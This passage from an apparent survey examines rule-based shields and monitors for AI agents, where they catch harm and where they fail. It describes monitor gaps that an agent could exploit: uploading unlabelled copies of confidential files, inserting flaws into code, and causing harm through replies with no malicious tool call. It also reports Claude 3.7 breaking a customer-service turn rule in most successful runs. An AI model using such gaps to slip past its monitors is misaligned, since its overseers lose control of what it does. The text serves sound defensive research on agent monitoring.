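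Even a correct translation of a policy into a shield's rules can be too literal. Some customer-service policies forbid an agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of the runs in which it achieved the right outcome. A shield that enforced the rule would have intervened in nearly all of those runs, and the benefit to customers is unclear.

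### Deciding whether a predicate is true

Formal rules use predicates such as "authenticated" or "confidential", and some part of the system has to determine whether these are true. In the shop, "authenticated" means that a lookup by email address returned the order's owner. Agent-C guarantees only that this lookup happened, so anyone who knows Sofia Li's email address can pass the check.

A bad text match can cause mistakes. In an early version of Kekatos and colleagues' rules, "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor treated those tools as approvals. After corrections, their keyword method assigned only 47 of 54 tools to exactly the right categories.

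"Confidential" is harder to define. Tether's users label files by name or location, and Tether carries the labels over when an agent copies the data. If someone saved a copy of the server inventory under another name before Tether started, that copy might have no label, and the agent could upload it. Tether also raises false alarms. Of the 74 it raised, 17 occurred because a search through all files opens the confidential ones too, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

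A learned classifier could label documents by their content. But if it missed 6% of confidential documents, the agent could still upload those documents under a perfectly enforced ban on uploading anything labelled confidential. MENTOR already depends on a language model to turn task descriptions and tool results into labels. If each label independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and a task needs 20 labels, about 18% of tasks will have at least one wrong label.

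### Harm that no rule names

Some harmful actions look just like permitted ones. An agent allowed to edit a program can add a flaw to it, and no rule about files or network traffic will detect this. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other can't be judged without examining content. ContrAgent has a similar gap. In 82% of the AgentDojo attacks that it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, and in some of these the harm was in the agent's written reply.

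Rules also tend to catch the kinds of harm their writers anticipated. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules flagged 24% of unsafe records and 16% of safe ones. Xiao and colleagues based their rules on R-Judge's own list of risks. Those rules caught 87% of unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe.

A learned filter can catch harms that nobody listed, because it judges how an action relates to the user's request. For example, deleting a remote branch is harmful if the agent misread the instruction. A formal rule against deleting branches would prevent this, but it would also block the deletion when the user asked for it. A rule that permits deletion on request needs a way to tell what the user requested. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted classifier for such judgements, but their guarantees would then hold only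 when the classifier is right.
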